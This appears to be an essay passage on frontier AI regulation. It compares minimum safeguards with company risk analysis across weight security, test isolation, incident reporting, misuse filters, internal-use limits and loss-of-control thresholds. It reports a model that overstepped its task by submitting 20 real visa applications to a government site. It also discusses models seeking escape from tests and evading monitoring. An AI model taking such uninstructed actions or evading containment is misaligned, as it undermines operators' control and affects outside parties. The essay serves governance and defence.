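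Tailored analysis also works only if an outsider can reject it. In the model, letting firms decide for themselves has no benefit, however good their analysis is, because their interests differ from society's.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) use a different method in *From Principles to Rules* but reach similar conditions. They ask how well people understand a risk, whether a specific behaviour would clearly reduce it, how much firms need legal certainty, and how well firms' incentives match the public interest. Applying these questions to nine safety practices, they favour specific rules for reporting, broad principles for preventing misuse and for frontier safety frameworks, and something in between for security.

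Their overall advice is to start with broad principles, oversee companies closely, urgently build regulators' expertise, and add more rules as good practice emerges. These parts depend on one another. A legislature that adopts the principles without the oversight gets something like the American health rule, under which many risk analyses have been inadequate.

Schuett and colleagues also point out that American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from specific rules towards principles. This shift began in the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. But nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators start out knowing less than the companies, so writing detailed rules early is riskier for them.

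A second way to sort safeguards comes from *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), which separates problems on which scientists lack consensus, problems where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and problems where people agree on what to do but do it badly. The paper doesn't propose solutions, but minimum safeguards seem best suited to the third kind. Where scientists disagree, a fixed rule could easily require the wrong thing.

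### How far the cybersecurity evidence carries over

Cybersecurity rules cover thousands of organisations, whereas perhaps 5 to 15 companies develop the most advanced models. A regulator can examine each company closely, which favours tailoring. But tailoring helps less if the companies are similar. With five high-risk developers out of six, a universal mandate in the model gains 71 and a perfectly targeted one gains 75, so identifying the low-risk developer adds only 4. With so few companies, nobody will be able to rank AI safeguards from thousands of insurance claims either, so regulators will have to rely more on engineering arguments, which are stronger for old controls than for new ones.

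AI developers also have far more technical skill than a typical clinic or shop. This favours company-specific analysis, since compliance had no measurable effect on security at mature hospitals. Skill improves a company's risk estimates but doesn't change who bears the harm. It also doesn't guarantee that someone checks the basics, as the open connections in the 2026 hacking tests showed.

Harms from frontier AI may be much rarer and larger than those from ordinary breaches. Suppose a theft of model weights would cause harm of 20,000, and a safeguard with a cost of 5 would eliminate a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of theft. The safeguard prevents expected harm of 20. If the chance is really 1 in 10,000, it prevents only 2 and isn't worth its cost. Without the safeguard, ten developers would have a 95% chance of seeing no theft over five years in the first case and a 99.5% chance in the second,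 so they would learn almost nothing from a clean record about which estimate is right.

This makes it hard to prove a company's optimistic estimate wrong. It also weakens liability, because a firm worth 1,000 can pay for at most a twentieth of the harm. Both points favour minimum safeguards, especially cheap ones, but the lack of data also makes expensive ones hard to justify.

AI also changes faster than most of the systems that cybersecurity rules protect. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days, so an annual certificate would cover about three of them. But they expect only tests of a model's behaviour to go out of date quickly, as people find new ways around its safeguards. They expect checks on logging, access control and monitoring to last longer, and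 checks on who makes decisions to last longest. Rapid change is therefore a good reason to leave the choice of model-level methods open, but it is a weak argument against regulating access to the weights.

Older security controls may still work against attackers who now use AI. In its *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026), NSA reports that its recommended measures, which include multi-factor login, patching and keeping an inventory of the network, held up when it tested them against AI-generated attack plans. The agency warns against relying on these measures alone.

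The hardest difference is that models can act. A stolen patient record doesn't try to leave the hospital, but a model under test may look for a way out. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, describe three cybersecurity methods that developers could borrow:

| Method | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | List the kinds of protection an organisation needs, such as insider security | Hard to set priorities or see which threats it misses |
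| Lifecycle | List what to do at each stage of development | Can miss protections that apply at every stage |
| Threat-based | Catalogue attackers' methods and counter them | Covers only deliberate attackers |

The threat-based method would miss a model that causes harm while trying to finish its task, unless the developer treated the model itself as a possible attacker. The functional method is better suited to setting minimum safeguards because it can protect against threats nobody has thought of. For example, a locked connection works against a thief, a careless engineer and a model, although a capable model may find a flaw in the lock.

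Models' ability to act favours common rules on containment and company-specific analysis of behaviour. Anthropic had to replay its own models' runs to learn why each model had misbehaved. Ee and colleagues recommend several independent layers of protection for this reason. They also found that AI had no equivalent of NIST's catalogue of about 1,000 security controls. The European code has since filled part of that gap for security, but not for model behaviour.

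### Six safeguards

These conditions favor different approaches for different safeguards. Confidence here refers to the choice of approach, not to how much harm each safeguard would prevent, which nobody can yet estimate.

| Safeguard | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weight access controls | Minimum against criminals and insiders | High |
| | Reviewed analysis, with government help, against states | Moderate |
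| Test isolation | Minimum, with stronger isolation for more capable models | High |
| Incident reporting | Minimum | High |
| Filters against biological misuse | Required result, with the method left to the company | Moderate |
| Limits on internal use | Minimum for logging and monitoring | Moderate |
| | Reviewed analysis for what models may do | Low |
| Thresholds for loss of control | Company analysis that an outsider can reject, for now | Low |

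Three controls on access to model weights meet all four conditions for a minimum safeguard: a register of copies, a small number of people with access, and multi-factor login. A theft mostly harms outsiders, specialists broadly agree on how to stop ordinary criminals, and an inspector can compare the register with the servers. Schuett and colleagues put security only in the middle of their range because controls depend heavily on how a company implements them, but they accept that experts had already written fairly prescriptive guidance. Leading developers probably have most of these controls already, which is the best objection to requiring them. If so, the rule adds little burden for those developers and still protects against any developer that lacks the controls. Protection against states is different because experts disagree and the measures can be very expensive.

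**Test isolation.** Checking a test machine's isolation by trying to reach an outside address takes almost no effort, so it is probably worthwhile even at a low-risk developer. A later case shows why isolation should be the default. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them.

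*Governance earns its keep when it stops a successful-looking task* (Neely, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had proved that its monitoring worked. Anthropic chose this flat rule even though it knew its own models in detail. A general rule would still need exceptions for tests that depend on the internet. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends that developers verify and strengthen containment before restarting a model after an incident, but its ten practices are voluntary.

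**Incident reporting.** Reporting an incident embarrasses the company, while the benefits go mainly to other developers and the public, so voluntary reporting will be too rare or too slow. Neely reports that OpenAI's Jason Kwon told an Australian inquiry in October that the company had waited to understand the facts before telling affected parties, and had learned that telling them early was better. With a fixed deadline, companies would know before an incident how soon they had to report it.

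The choice of trigger is less certain. The visa applications injured nobody, so they would probably fall outside the part of California's definition that covers loss of control. NIST, NSA and CISA instead define an incident by the model's actions, which must be significant, uninstructed, and compromise its operator's limits or controls. This is a better trigger because a company can usually apply it within days, although "significant" needs examples. Too broad a definition could give the regulator too many trivial reports. Hoefer reports that a White House task force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately and has asked an official to design a reporting process.

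**Filters against biological misuse.** The harm would fall on the public, and three leading developers nearly agree on the first danger threshold. Both facts favour a minimum safeguard, but the best methods are still changing, which favours company analysis. Schuett and colleagues suggest requiring a result, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, and letting the company choose the technique. A regulator could, for example, hire testers to spend a fixed number of hours trying to get past the filters, using methods the company hasn't seen. If the test were public and unchanging, companies could train their models to pass it without making them much safer, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests.

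**Limits on internal use.** A developer's staff may use a model for months before its release, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak controls on such use among ten gaps in British AI policy. It would be reasonable to require every developer to record which models it runs, what they can access and what they do, and to have someone who can stop them. OpenAI adopted monitoring this broad only after the Hugging Face intrusion.

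It is harder to decide in advance which tasks to allow. A model that summarises documents and one that trains its successor carry very different risks, and a rule that treated them alike would hinder harmless work. The company has a strong commercial reason to judge its most useful internal model safe, so someone outside the company should review that judgement. Confidence is low because there is little public evidence about which limits are effective.

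**Thresholds for loss of control.** A loss-of-control threshold would mark the level of ability at which people might no longer be able to monitor or stop a model. The enormous potential harm to outsiders favours a common rule, as does the incentive for a company racing its rivals to judge the risk optimistically. But nobody knows where the threshold should be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that company frameworks differ in their thresholds, how often they require tests, and the safety margin between the tests and the thresholds.

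OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), partly because a company that holds back alone falls behind its rivals. The first threshold would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is easy to measure but gives little direct evidence of whether a model would evade control. The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold would be or how to pass the check.

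An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies publish hazard levels and the safeguards for each within six months, including for loss of control. Six months seems too short to set a precise threshold, though agencies could set a provisional one and test it against real incidents. In the meantime, companies should analyze the risks, and a public body should be able to reject their analysis. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that government must decide which risks society accepts. This is right in principle, but a government needs people who understand the models to use that power well.

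### Hybrid designs

Most of these verdicts combine minimum safeguards with company analysis. In the simplest hybrid, the minimum covers cheap, well-understood measures, and each company analyses what else it needs. This suits the security of model weights, where the minimum can stop criminals and the analysis can address threats from states. However, companies may never do the analysis if nobody checks for it, as with Cyber Essentials.

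Outside audits can help with this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The first, roughly the best of current practice, would be the baseline for frontier developers. The second, a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, gives auditors more access to confidential information and covers the whole organisation, including internal use. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible, and only the fourth could rule out serious deception by the company.

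Auditors also need a standard to check companies against. In September 2026, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a voluntary commitment with the White House that centres on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation but sees unanswered questions. Minimum safeguards prevent a company with modest promises from passing an audit easily, as it would if the auditor could check only whether it did what it promised.

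A second design lets a company either adopt the required safeguard or show that it has an equivalent, as the European code and the payment card standard do. Suppose a high-risk firm can replace a safeguard that costs 5 with one that costs 2, and reviewing the substitute costs 1. Society saves 2 if the substitute works as well, but a substitute that is only half as effective also causes 10 in extra harm. The option is therefore worthwhile only if fewer than one in five approved substitutes are that weak. Reviewers have to be good at detecting weak substitutes, and they should approve a substitute before the company relies on it.

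Minimum safeguards can also have an expiry date. Suppose half the firms are high-risk, so the safeguard prevents an average harm of 10.5 in its first year. If that benefit then falls by 2.1 a year as attackers adapt, the safeguard prevents 6.3 in the third year and 4.2 in the fourth, which is less than its cost of 5. The rule should then lapse after three years unless the regulator renews or replaces it. Because checks go out of date at different rates, a rule on filters might need review every year and a rule on access to weights perhaps every five years.

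Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit finding should lapse automatically when an assumption behind it stops being true. A new model release or a serious incident could similarly trigger a fresh check. A fixed review date is easier to administer, but it may come months after a model has made the safeguard useless.

Expiry dates are also risky because a legislature may fail to renew a rule in time, which is how the US government lost its power to inspect chemical plants. It would be safer to put the required result and the inspection powers in permanent law and let only the detailed measures expire. If a rule on a particular filter lapsed, developers would still have to prevent biological misuse and let inspectors test how well they did it.

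### Whether a floor becomes a ceiling

Critics of minimum standards worry that companies will do only what the list requires. In the worked model this does no harm, because no firm would have adopted the safeguard without the requirement. The objection matters when some firms would have done more. Suppose each careful firm would have prevented 30 units of harm but drops to the required 20, while each careless firm rises from 0 to 20. Leaving aside the cost of the safeguards, the minimum standard is still a net gain unless there are at least two careful firms for every careless one.

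Frontier AI could come close to that ratio, since several leading developers already exceed any likely minimum. But there is little evidence from cybersecurity that strong organisations cut back. At mature hospitals, compliance had no measurable effect on security in either direction. Most Cyber Essentials users also went beyond the five controls, though this may be a selection effect. AI companies could still cut back, since they face stronger pressure to release products quickly.

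Safeguards can also fall when there is no legal floor, as OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals allows. A floor would limit that decline.

The risk is greater if the law treats meeting the minimum safeguards as proof of safety. A company that can't be sued or fined once it has met them has little reason to look for dangers they don't cover. The European code avoids this because following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Regulators can also require analysis beyond the minimum and raise the minimum when most developers have exceeded it. But if they raise it too readily, a company might avoid adopting a better safeguard because it expects the regulator to make it compulsory.
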